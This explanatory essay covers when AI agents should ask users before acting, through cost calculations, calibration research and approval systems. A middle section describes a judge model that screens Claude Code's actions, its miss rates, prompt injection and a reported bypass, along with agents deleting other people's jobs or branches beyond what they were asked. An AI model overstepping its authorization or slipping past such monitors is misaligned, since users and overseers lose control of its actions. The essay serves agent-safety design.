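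Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with two games in which each question deducts 0.05 points. In the animal game, where a correct guess earns 1 point, their agent stopped after eight questions, when it was only 55% sure, and correctly guessed an alpaca. An agent that waited until it was 90% sure would have continued to question 17.

In the diagnosis game, where a correct answer earns 10 points, the agent reached 90% confidence after nine questions. The threshold policy would have stopped there with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The value of another question was still 0.70, well above its cost, so the agent continued to question 13 and correctly diagnosed constipation. The researchers chose these two games as illustrations, so the examples explain the mechanism but don't show how often it helps.

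### A fare that expires during a meeting

The choice becomes harder when the user may not reply in time. The agent with two flights is still 80% sure that its user wants the earlier one, but it is now 14:10, the user is in a meeting until 15:00, and the airline will hold the fare only until 14:40. The user has given the agent permission to buy. All the numbers are invented, including the dollar value of the user's attention.

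If the agent books now, it has a 20% chance of buying the wrong ticket, which would cost $400. The expected cost is 0.2 × $400 = $80.

If the agent waits until 15:00, the user can choose the right flight, but there is a 60% chance that the fare will have risen by $150. The expected cost of waiting is 0.6 × $150 = $90.

**Sending a message** costs $10 in disruption, and the user has a 50% chance of replying in time. If they don't, the agent books its best guess, which has an expected cost of $80 and is cheaper than waiting. The total expected cost is $10 + (0.5 × $80) = $50.

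**Calling** costs $40, because the user has to leave the meeting or whisper through it, but they answer 90% of the time. The expected cost is $40 + (0.1 × $80) = $48.

**Send a message, then call if necessary.** The agent sends a message at once, which costs $10, and calls shortly before the hold ends if it has no reply. It has to call half the time, at the $48 expected cost just calculated, so the total expected cost is $10 + (0.5 × $48) = $34.

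The agent should send the message and call if no reply has arrived by about 14:30, so that there is still time for the call.

The $34 figure is correct only if someone who has ignored a message is as likely as anyone else to answer the phone. They may be less likely to if they have put the phone away. In the worst case consistent with these numbers, every missed call would follow an unanswered message. Calls made after an unanswered message would then succeed 80% of the time, and the plan would cost $38 and still be the best option.

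The best choice changes with the circumstances:

| Option | Original case | Wrong ticket costs $30 | Call costs $150 | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book now | $80 | **$6** | $80 | $80 |
| Wait until 15:00 | $90 | $90 | $90 | **$0** |
| Message | $50 | $13 | **$50** | $10 |
| Call | $48 | $41 | $158 | $40 |
| Message, then call | **$34** | $30 | $89 | $30 |

If the airline let the user change the ticket for a fee, a wrong ticket might cost only $30. The expected loss from a mistake would then be $6, less than the $10 cost of a message, so the agent should book its best guess without asking. The user can correct a wrong booking after the meeting.

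Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built such corrections into their method. Their agent compares the value of asking before it acts with the value of acting and then hearing what was wrong. In tests with a small language model, when simulated users could correct an answer instead of having to accept it, only this method, of those compared, needed fewer questions and corrections in total. The calculation depends on the user noticing the mistake, though, and someone who never opens a booking confirmation won't notice a mistake in it until they get to the airport.

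If the user is giving a presentation, a call might cost $150 in embarrassment and lost time. Even a perfect answer can save the user only $80, the expected cost of booking now, so the call isn't worth making even if the user is certain to pick up. The agent should send a message instead and, if no reply comes, book its best guess.

With no deadline, the fare will be the same at 15:00, so the agent should hold the question until the meeting ends, when answering it will be almost no trouble for the user. In the last column of the table, an agent that gets no reply waits until 15:00 instead of guessing. The agent should also wait if the risk of a fare rise is small enough. If the chance of the $150 rise were only 10%, waiting would cost $15, while sending a message and then waiting if nobody replied would cost $10 + (0.5 × $15) = $17.50. Waiting is the best choice if the chance of the rise is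 below about 13%.

Software made this kind of comparison long before language models. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003) describes a Microsoft prototype that did so for each of a user's devices and each style of alert. It estimated how likely the alert was to reach the user and displayed the alert's net value in dollars, after subtracting the cost of disruption. It delayed messages with a negative net value.

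### How wrong the costs can be

Nobody knows the dollar cost of a message to a particular user. The Microsoft prototype started with default costs, which users adjusted with sliders. Dong and colleagues assigned the same cost to every question. They call this a simplification and leave better models of mental effort to later research. People who have just answered nine questions would probably find the tenth more burdensome than the first.

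The guesses don't always have to be accurate. In the original flight case, the message could cost up to $24 before a call alone became the better plan. If the message still cost $10, the call could cost up to $72 before the agent should rely on the message alone. A designer therefore doesn't need to decide whether a call costs $30 or $60, because the agent should do the same thing either way.

The decision also depends on the agent's estimate of the stakes. If a wrong ticket would cost less than about $222, the agent should send the message but not follow it with a call. Below $100, it shouldn't ask at all. An agent that can't tell a changeable ticket from a nonrefundable one could make the wrong decision even if it knew exactly how its user felt about interruptions.

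### When the agent misjudges its own knowledge

The calculation also depends on the agent's 80% estimate being accurate. Suppose the agent is right 80% of the time in situations like this but believes it is right 97% of the time. It will calculate an expected loss of 0.03 × $400 = $12 from booking now, compared with $16 for sending a message, so it will book without asking. The average loss will be $80. Applying the formula carefully doesn't correct this, because the error is in the agent's estimate of its own accuracy.

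Dong and colleagues found that their models' confidence matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for medical diagnoses, where a mistake carried ten times the penalty. Their method still did well on the combined score, so rough probabilities can be good enough for choosing questions, though perhaps not for deciding on a single high-stakes action.

Developers can measure and correct a wrong percentage, but a possibility the agent never considered is harder to deal with. If the user wants to take the train, an agent that assigns 80% to one flight and 20% to the other has left out the right answer. It will also underestimate the value of an open question such as "How do you want to travel?" because it hasn't accounted for the reply that would make the question useful. Dong and colleagues avoided this difficulty by giving their agents fixed lists of actions and possible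 answers. In their tests on ambiguous questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had the model propose and score five interpretations of each request. This is closer to what a working agent must do, but the model is more likely to miss one.

Results from one setting may not carry over to another. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) found that an adapted value-of-information method saved no attention in simulated customer service, though this version scored questions by information gain instead of by the expected improvement in the result.

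### Questions that are useful only together

Dong's and Nguyen-Hien's methods both estimate what the agent would do after the next answer, but not what it might learn from another question after that. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their estimate "myopic".

This can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose the user would prefer the later flight only if a client dinner goes ahead and a colleague can stay for it. The agent estimates that each has an independent 45% chance. The chance of both is 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, so the agent is again about 80% sure that the user would prefer the earlier flight.

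If the agent asks about the dinner and the user says "yes", the chance that the user wants the later flight rises to 45%, but the earlier flight is still the better choice. If the user says "no", the earlier flight is certainly right. The agent would book the earlier flight after either answer, so it gives the question a value of zero. It values the question about the colleague at zero for the same reason, and books without asking either one. Yet the two answers together would have told it exactly which flight to book and avoided an expected loss of about $81.

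An agent could avoid this weakness by considering pairs of questions, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Here it would be easier to ask "Which flight do you want?", which has a high value even when the agent looks only one step ahead. The weakness does the most harm in tasks where no single question is enough, such as planning a conference or designing a database.

### When the user has not given permission

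If an agent is 99% sure that its user would agree to a purchase, the value of the information it would gain by asking is close to zero. When the purchase requires approval, the agent still has to ask, because the user may want to make the decision.

Designers can respect this by removing unauthorized actions from the options before the agent compares them. Suppose the user asked the agent to find a flight but didn't authorize it to buy one. If nobody answers, the agent can't act on its best guess and has to wait, which costs $90. Sending a message and then calling has an expected cost of $10 + 0.5 × ($40 + 0.1 × $90) = $34.50.

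That is only 50 cents more than before, and the agent should begin the same way. But if the user answers neither the message nor the call, the agent must now let the hold expire at 14:40, even though it estimates that buying the earlier flight would cost the user $10 less on average.

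## Estimating the risk of acting without asking

In the flight example, the agent had a 20% chance of buying the wrong ticket, and a wrong ticket cost $400. A real agent has to estimate both numbers, perhaps hundreds of times in one task. It can estimate the probability of an error from its own behavior, such as how sure it claims to be. The harm depends on facts outside the agent, such as who will read an email or whether a backup exists.

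### What a mistake costs and who pays

The harm from a mistaken action includes the damage done before anyone notices, the work of repair, and whatever the repair can't restore. Suppose an agent merges the records of two customers who are both called Anna Schmidt, and keeps a copy of the originals. If the user notices that afternoon, separating the records takes ten minutes. If nobody notices for three weeks, one Anna may have received the other's invoices. Staff will also have added new orders to the merged record, which they would lose by restoring the old copy. A backup makes the repair easier, but it helps less as time passes, and it can't undo sending invoices to the wrong customer.

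Some of that harm falls on the customers, so an agent that counted only its user's time would underestimate it. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Users can accept risks only to their own work, so in such a case the agent may need to ask the colleague whose work is at risk.

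Anthropic graded real coding sessions for harm on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The scale combines the size of the harm, how far it spreads and whether anyone can reverse it. These scores are enough for comparing sessions, but an agent needs at least a rough estimate of the harm in minutes or dollars, because it can't weigh a 7 against ten minutes of its user's time.

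### Drafting an email and sending it

Suppose an agent writes to a customer to offer a 15% discount, and there is a 5% chance that this is the wrong figure. If the agent saves the email as a draft, the user will correct any mistake before sending it, at a cost of $2 in time. If the agent sends the email itself, the firm has to honor a mistaken offer, which costs $600. With these invented numbers:

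risk of drafting = 0.05 × $2 = $0.10

risk of sending = 0.05 × $600 = $30

If a message to the user costs $10, as it did in the flight example, the agent should write the draft without asking but ask before sending it, even though the email and the chance of an error are the same in both cases. Correcting the draft would cost less than asking first, even if the agent were certain to get the discount wrong. The agent should send the email without asking only if it is more than 98.3% sure of the discount.

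The draft is safe only if the user reads it carefully. If the user misses one mistake in five, the risk of drafting becomes 0.05 × (0.8 × $2 + 0.2 × $600), or about $6. That is still less than the cost of a message, but about sixty times the first estimate. Similarly, an "undo send" button that disappears after 30 seconds doesn't help a user who is in a meeting for the next hour.

Designers may find it easier to reduce the harm from a mistake than to improve the agent's estimate of that harm. If the agent holds each outgoing email for two hours and the user checks the queue at lunch, most mistakes do little more harm than a mistake in a draft.

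### Asking the agent how sure it is

The simplest way to estimate the probability of an error is to have the agent state its confidence. A useful confidence score should be higher when the agent is right than when it is wrong. It should also be well calibrated, so that an agent reporting 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. A score can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. For example, an agent might report 95% confidence before its successes and 85% before its failures, but succeed only a third of the time.

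*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models on long research tasks. The models searched the web to answer difficult questions and stated their confidence at every step. Their average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

Given one successful run and one failed run, the successful run had the higher final confidence score about 85% of the time. Halfway through, the figure was at most 60%, when guessing would give 50%. Li and colleagues also tried measures based on the probabilities the models assigned to each word they wrote, but these did no better at the halfway point. Combining several measures didn't help either.

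They attribute much of this to agents changing course. In 87% of runs on one set of questions, the agent explicitly changed its approach at least once, and the average was 8.5 changes per run. An agent's confidence at step ten may therefore be in an idea it drops at step twelve.

If an agent asked for help whenever its confidence halfway through a run was below 90%, it would catch 96% of the runs that were going to fail. But only 64% of its requests would come from runs that were going to fail, and since 62% of all runs failed, it would do almost as well by asking every time. At the end of the run, the same threshold caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the runs it flagged had failed.

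Confidence halfway through a task was more informative when the task involved changing files on a computer. For the three models tested on these tasks, a successful run had a higher score than a failed one between 66% and 78% of the time. This is encouraging, because an agent can do more damage by changing files than by reading web pages. But these scores predict whether the whole task will succeed, while an agent about to send an email needs to estimate whether that email is wrong. An agent could complete its task and still delete something important along the way.

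Developers can train agents to judge their own chances of success more accurately. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent rewarded for confidence scores that matched the outcome of its task. In a text-based simulation of household chores, the average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to below 12, and it completed as many tasks as before. The trained agent recognized from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was worse at telling a good attempt at a task from a bad one, so its confidence would be more useful for deciding whether to start a task alone than whether to stop partway through.

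Another approach leaves the agent unchanged and corrects its scores afterwards. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a separate program on the record of a whole run, including how confidence changes from step to step. The paper reports that the program works on new kinds of task without retraining, but Li and colleagues point out that the paper did not test prediction partway through a run.

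### Comparing repeated attempts

A developer can also have the agent do the same task several times and see whether the results agree. If the agent chooses supplier A in seven of eight attempts, that choice is probably safer than if it had chosen A in only five.

Li and colleagues compared eight attempts at each question by two of their models. On both sets of web-search questions, the confidence a model stated at the end of a single run predicted success better than any measure of agreement between attempts. On a set of expert-level exam questions, the best measure of agreement did better. Agreement is therefore a reasonable check, but it takes eight times the computing. The measures also needed completed attempts, so they couldn't be used to warn anyone during the first run.

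To check whether it would write an email the same way each time, an agent can write eight drafts and compare them before sending one. Even if the drafts agree perfectly, they could all share an error. For example, if the address book contains an old address, all eight drafts will use it.

### Setting a threshold from past decisions

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a rule with a known error rate. Allen Ren and colleagues applied it to robots in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), which introduced the KnowNo system. A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, with a metal bowl and a plastic one on the table, had to decide whether to ask which one the person meant.

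For an agent choosing among suppliers, a version with a 90% target works like this:

1. The developer collects 99 past decisions for which the right choice is known.
2. For each decision, the developer records the probability that the model gave to the right choice.
3. The tenth-lowest of these probabilities becomes the threshold. Suppose it is 15%.
4. Facing a new decision, the agent keeps every option to which it gives at least 15%.
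5. If exactly one option is left, the agent acts. Otherwise it asks.

If the agent gives supplier A 70%, B 20% and C 10%, it keeps A and B, so it asks. If it gives A 88%, B 8% and C 4%, it keeps only A, so it chooses A without asking. The options it keeps will include the right one at least 90% of the time, even if the model is badly overconfident, because the threshold for keeping an option is based on how the model scored earlier decisions.

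The guarantee holds only if the new decisions resemble the old ones. It also covers all decisions together, including those where the agent asks. If the agent asks about 60 decisions in 100, all ten permitted errors could fall among the 40 it makes alone, and it would be wrong on a quarter of those. Like any single confidence threshold, the method does not account for the size of the harm unless the designer sets a stricter target for dangerous actions.

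### Waiting for repeated failures

An agent can ask for help after a set number of failures instead of estimating its confidence. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) used this trigger in AHCE, a system for an agent playing Minecraft. Each part of a task had a step limit, and exceeding it counted as a failure. After more than three failures in a row, the agent asked a human player for advice.

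Ten experienced players each advised the agent on 15 tasks. On hard tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, the agent succeeded 82% of the time with help and 10% of the time alone. A hard task took about 21 minutes, and the player spent an average of 79 seconds of that helping. With a simpler version, which showed the player a log of the agent's actions, the agent succeeded 68% of the time, so most of the improvement came from having any help.

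Wang and colleagues also varied the number of failures allowed. In the pickaxe task, raising the limit from one to three cut the player's share of the total time from nearly 30% to about 10%. The success rate fell sharply at limits above three. A limit of three probably won't suit other work, where a failed attempt may do much more harm than it does in a game.

A failure count doesn't rely on the agent's self-assessment, so overconfidence can't distort it. But it detects only an agent that is stuck, so it suits clarifying questions better than approval requests. If an agent emails a confidential price list to the wrong customer, the email program reports success on the first attempt and the count stays at zero.

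### Sorting actions by type

Many products estimate harm by sorting actions into fixed tiers. Anthropic's apps let users decide, for each type of action, whether Claude may always perform it, may perform it only with approval, or may never perform it. A user might let Claude read their calendar without asking but require approval before it sends an invitation.

Fixed tiers are predictable, and an agent can't make an exception by deciding that a particular invitation is harmless. They are also crude, because they treat an invitation to lunch with one colleague the same as an invitation to 400 clients.

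The same action can also have different effects in different projects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out temporary files. In one project it deletes files that the computer can regenerate, but in another, where someone has set the command up differently, it deletes the source code and its history. Any tier the designer chooses for the command will be wrong for one of the projects.

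### A second model as the judge

Developers can have a separate AI model judge each action in context. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, combines such a judge with fixed tiers. By November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic explains that the agent can read and search files without a judgment. It can also edit files inside the project folder without one, because programmers normally keep earlier versions there and can restore them. The judge reviews all other actions, including typed commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

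The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the judge that a deletion is safe. It also removes tool results, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the judge worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. But without this material, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the judge can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up.

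The judge has to decide whether the user authorized the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tries to delete branches from the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion is permanent, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

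Each judgment has up to two stages. A quick first pass leans toward blocking, and wrongly stopped 8.5% of the ordinary actions in Anthropic's test. The judge then reasons longer about any action the first pass stopped. This second stage reduced wrongly blocked ordinary actions to 0.4%, but raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

Anthropic had a practical reason to accept more misses in exchange for fewer needless blocks. When the judge blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a needless block usually leads to one retry and no interruption. But after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to step in. If the judge needlessly blocked 8.5% of actions, an agent that did nothing wrong would reach twenty blocks after about 235 actions. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000.

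### How often the judge is wrong

The 17% figure represents about nine misses among 52 actions, which Anthropic collected from real sessions in which its agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The judge did better on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere, missing 5.7%.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands Anthropic had planted in its paid testers' sessions, while the testers blocked 13.6%. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This second comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier projects.

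An outside stress test of auto mode produced far worse results. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the test covered 128 scenarios that varied how much an action would affect and how risky it was. The judge missed 70.3% of the overstepping actions that reached it. Auto mode as a whole missed 81%, including actions that the fixed tiers allowed without sending them to the judge.

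| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff | – | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% | – |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
| 1,053 planted commands | 11% | – |
| Outside stress test, 253 actions | 81% | 19.8% |

The rates differ so much mainly because they were measured on different kinds of actions. An obviously dangerous planted command is easier to judge than an action that goes slightly beyond a vague request. The miss rate a particular user should expect depends on how clearly that user gives instructions and what the agent can access, so it can't be taken directly from any of these figures.

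Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, objected to auto mode when it appeared, arguing in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that protections based on AI are unpredictable by nature. His main concern was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. He preferred a sandbox, a closed environment that limits access to files and network connections by fixed rules. Anthropic argues against relying on a sandbox because it needs constant upkeep, with new settings for each new ability, and because tasks that need the network break the isolation.

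After the August results, Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, had attempted 720 such attacks, and none succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But the same models resisted almost as well with every permission check switched off, with an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeding. The test therefore provides little evidence of how much protection the judge adds. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger claimed to have an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time.

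Anthropic concedes part of the criticism. It says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also says that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully. The 89% shows that the judge was better than inattentive testers, but Anthropic hasn't compared it with a careful expert.

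### Looking at the effects first

A judge can estimate harm more accurately if it sees what an action does. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, saves the state of an isolated workspace, runs the agent's command there, and gives a judge a short report of what changed. Caper keeps the changes if the judge approves them. Otherwise, it restores the saved state and tells the agent why.

Wu and colleagues tested it on 682 programming tasks in which an agent could easily do damage while following a reasonable-looking request. Without any approval step, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper. They ran auto mode with models from other companies, so the 14.8% doesn't measure the product Anthropic's customers use.

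They also made 102 pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, where the command was destructive in one task and harmless in the other. With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the judge blocked only 1% of the harmless ones. When the same judge had to predict the command's effects instead of observing them, harm fell to 3.9%, but the judge blocked 62% of the harmless tasks. An agent that relied on such predictions would often interrupt its user or abandon safe work.

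Running the command first added about half a second to each command that the judge allowed. But it works only for effects that the system can contain and reverse. Wu and colleagues cut off the network during the trial run, because restoring a workspace doesn't bring back data that has left it. An agent can't send an email as a trial either, and the closest it can get is writing a draft.

Wu and colleagues tested another system that showed the agent a summary of its changes after each command and let it undo them, but this worked less well. In 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, the agent never undid anything, and 33 of those 36 tasks ended in harm. So a designer who treats an action as reversible should also consider who will notice that it needs reversing.

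### Approvals that no estimate can waive

An agent that misunderstands its task is likely to misjudge the risk as well. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that a live customer database is a test copy. It estimates a 1% chance that deleting the database is a mistake, and $50 of harm if it is, for a risk of 50 cents. In fact the deletion is certainly a mistake and will cost $20,000, so the agent's one false belief has made both estimates far too low.

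A separate judge may avoid the error because it doesn't start from the agent's beliefs, though a judge built on a similar model may make the same mistake. A rule that the agent must get approval before deleting any database works even if the agent and the judge are both wrong about which database it is. The main argument for required approvals is that they protect the user when the risk estimate gives no reason to ask.

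Anthropic designed auto mode's judge never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or do it themselves, and a company can add further rules. But a model still has to recognize that an action is forbidden. Withholding access is a firmer protection, since an agent that can't access the firm's bank account can't make a payment from it, even if it misclassifies the payment.

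### The case against approving everything

Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Its evidence is that experienced users of Claude Code supervise differently from beginners. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often while it works, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people should be in a position to intervene, and that rules shouldn't prescribe how.

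Anthropic sells the agents that such a rule would slow down, and it did not measure whether the experienced users' sessions were safer. Stepping in also requires someone to be watching, and it cannot undo an email that has already been sent. But the test with planted commands supports the argument. The human testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would together have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. Requiring approval for everything would also worsen approval fatigue.

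The argument is much weaker against requiring approval only for irreversible actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a user whose agent took 1,000 actions would receive eight approval requests instead of 1,000, and could reasonably read them all.

Claude itself made those classifications, and about half the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. By contrast, an agent that answers a firm's email acts irreversibly each time it sends a reply. If it sends 60 emails a day, asking about each would soon produce the same careless approvals. Its user could give permission in advance for routine replies, such as confirming a meeting time, and require approval for any email that quotes a price or goes to someone new.

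## Estimating how long a decision can wait

An email that quotes a price to a new customer may need the user's approval, but not always immediately. The agent can hold the question until the user's meeting ends if the customer wants the quote by Friday, but not if the customer is choosing a supplier this afternoon.

Risk and urgency are separate, and a decision can be high or low on either:

| | Low urgency | High urgency |
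|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Naming a folder: act, and mention it in the final report | Reserving the last hotel room, with free cancellation: act now and tell the user afterwards |
| High risk | Deleting the old customer database after the move: ask at a convenient moment | Buying a nonrefundable ticket before the fare expires: ask now, and call if necessary |

A risky decision is not necessarily urgent. Deleting the database is the most dangerous action in the table, but keeping it for another week would do almost no harm, so the agent has no reason to phone the user about it during a meeting. The hotel booking matters far less but is more urgent, because the room may be gone by lunch.

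Paramedics also have to estimate how long each patient can wait. *Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 1997) describes experimental software for deciding which accident victims to move first. For one unconscious motorcyclist, the most likely diagnosis was a severe, permanent brain injury, which faster treatment does not usually improve. Most of the urgency came from a 10% chance of bleeding inside the skull, which would require getting the patient to a trauma center immediately.

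An agent should consider more than the most likely reading of a situation. If a client's ambiguous email is probably routine but has a one in ten chance of being a cancellation that takes effect at five, the agent can't treat it as routine.

### How loss grows over time

*Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) describes Protos, a medical program that decided how long to keep calculating before recommending a treatment. An emergency physician estimated how much harm each second of delay would do. In a case where the patient might need a dangerous breathing treatment, Protos stopped after 20 seconds. When the researchers lowered the estimated harm, it stopped after 40. The extra 20 seconds increased the program's confidence but did not change its recommendation against the treatment.

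Besides steadily growing losses and fixed deadlines, Horvitz and Seiver list uncertain deadlines, where nobody knows exactly when time will run out. Suppose an agent has a question at 11:00, and its user will be free at 12:30 and again at 17:00. With invented numbers, waiting would cost:

| Shape | Example | Loss by 12:30 | Loss by 17:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | A designer paid $20 an hour can't continue until the user picks a logo | $30 | $120 |
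| Uncertain deadline | Each hour, there is a 20% chance that someone takes the last cheap room; the next one costs $60 more | $17 | $44 |
| Deadline | A $60 discount ends at 14:00 | $0 | $60 |
| None until a date | A supplier charges $5 a day for late payment, starting on Saturday | $0 | $0 |

If a message costs the user $10 in disruption at 11:00 but $1 at 12:30, waiting saves $9. The agent should hold a question until 12:30 if the delay would cause a loss of less than $9. It should therefore ask about the logo and the room immediately, and hold the other two questions until 12:30. It can't hold the question about the discount until 17:00, though.

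The decision about the hotel room becomes less urgent as time passes. The expected loss grows by $12 in the first hour but by only about $4 in the sixth, because somebody has probably taken the room by then. Horvitz and colleagues point out that a message about a meeting also usually loses value more slowly once the meeting is over, since the reader can do less about it.

Waiting can also make a question unnecessary. Suppose the agent can't find a supplier's price list, and there is an 80% chance that the supplier will send it by 12:30. Asking now costs $10, and asking at 12:30 costs $1. If the agent waits, there is only a 20% chance that it will need to ask, so the expected cost is 20 cents.

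### Working out when to ask

The deadline for a question is usually earlier than the deadline for the task. Suppose the customer records must be in the new program by 17:00 on Friday. If the agent needs three hours to finish after it gets an answer, and the user may take two hours to reply, the agent has to ask by noon.

To estimate how long a decision can wait, the agent needs to know which steps depend on the answer. If it can move other records in the meantime, waiting does no harm until it runs out of other work. Even then, an idle agent doesn't by itself make the decision urgent, because its lost time matters little and there may be hours to spare. Delay matters more when people are idle. If three colleagues are on a call waiting for a file, each minute of delay wastes three minutes of working time.

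A question that arrives just before the deadline may also get a worse answer, so an agent should leave its user enough time to think as well as to reply. The usual calculation of the loss from delay assumes that someone will still choose the best action left. For cases where that person may choose a worse one, Horvitz and Seiver give a second formula that weights each later action by the probability that the person takes it.

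The agent can sometimes extend the time available for a decision. For example, a free 24-hour hold on a fare takes a minute to arrange and replaces an uncertain deadline with a known one. Horvitz and Seiver analyze a similar choice for paramedics, who can treat a patient at the roadside or drive straight to the hospital. Treatment delays the journey, so it is worthwhile only if it extends the time the patient can wait by more than the treatment takes.

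Much of the evidence about deadlines comes from messages. The email program that Horvitz and colleagues built in 1999 looked for future dates, phrases such as "as soon as possible", and attempts to arrange a meeting. It also checked whether the sender had written to the user alone or to a mailing list, and whether the user had replied to that person before. Using a language model can be a much better way to interpret a message than searching it for listed phrases, but it still requires the same facts about who is waiting and for what.

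### Work built on a guess

Some urgency comes from the agent's own progress. If the agent guesses that a quarterly report should use calendar quarters and the user meant fiscal quarters, it will have to redo every table it builds before finding out. The user's answer becomes less useful with each step, even if nothing outside the task has changed.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit:

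value of an answer now ≤ value of the same answer at the start × (1 − commitment)

Commitment is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing fact. If an answer would have been worth $80 at the start, and 10 of the agent's 40 actions depended on the missing fact, the answer is now worth at most 0.75 × $80 = $60. It may be worth less, because fitting the new fact into existing work takes effort and can introduce mistakes.

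The formula assumes that the agent can't undo its actions, and it counts them all equally. But an agent can reverse forty edits to a draft in a minute, while one email to a customer can fully commit a firm. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why answers lose value than for calculating how much they lose.

### Giving agents the answer at different times

Gulati and colleagues also ran an experiment to measure how quickly answers lose value. They took 84 versions of tasks from which other researchers had removed something the agent needed. It could be the goal (what to produce), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule to follow) or context. The tasks came from three benchmarks:

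- MCP-Atlas, with 36 versions of short tasks using software tools
- TheAgentCompany, with 30 versions of office tasks in a simulated firm
- SWE-Bench Pro, with 18 versions of repairs to real software

Four models attempted the MCP-Atlas tasks and three of them attempted the rest, for more than 6,000 runs in total. In some runs the agent had full instructions, and in others it never got the missing fact. In the remaining runs, a message supplied the fact after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the model normally needed with full instructions. A typical message was "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents couldn't ask questions, so the experiment measured the value of having an answer at each point, not the agents' skill at asking.

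Each model tried each task three times under each condition. The scores below show how often at least one of the three attempts succeeded, so they are higher than the success rate for a single attempt. The sample size is the number of model and task-version pairs.

| Missing fact | Pairs | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 18 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
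| Input, MCP-Atlas | 28 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 21 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 24 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 31 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a task was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 70% learning it no longer helped. In one task, the user wanted a file for a spreadsheet, and the instructions didn't give the format. All three models the paper describes chose the wrong format by default. Halfway through, two of them had to discard three to five actions to switch, and by 90% all three had finished the file in the wrong format.

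Missing inputs did less damage at first, because agents could partly make up for them by exploring. An agent that didn't know which table held the customer records could list the tables and look through them. Some of that work was useful even after the answer arrived.

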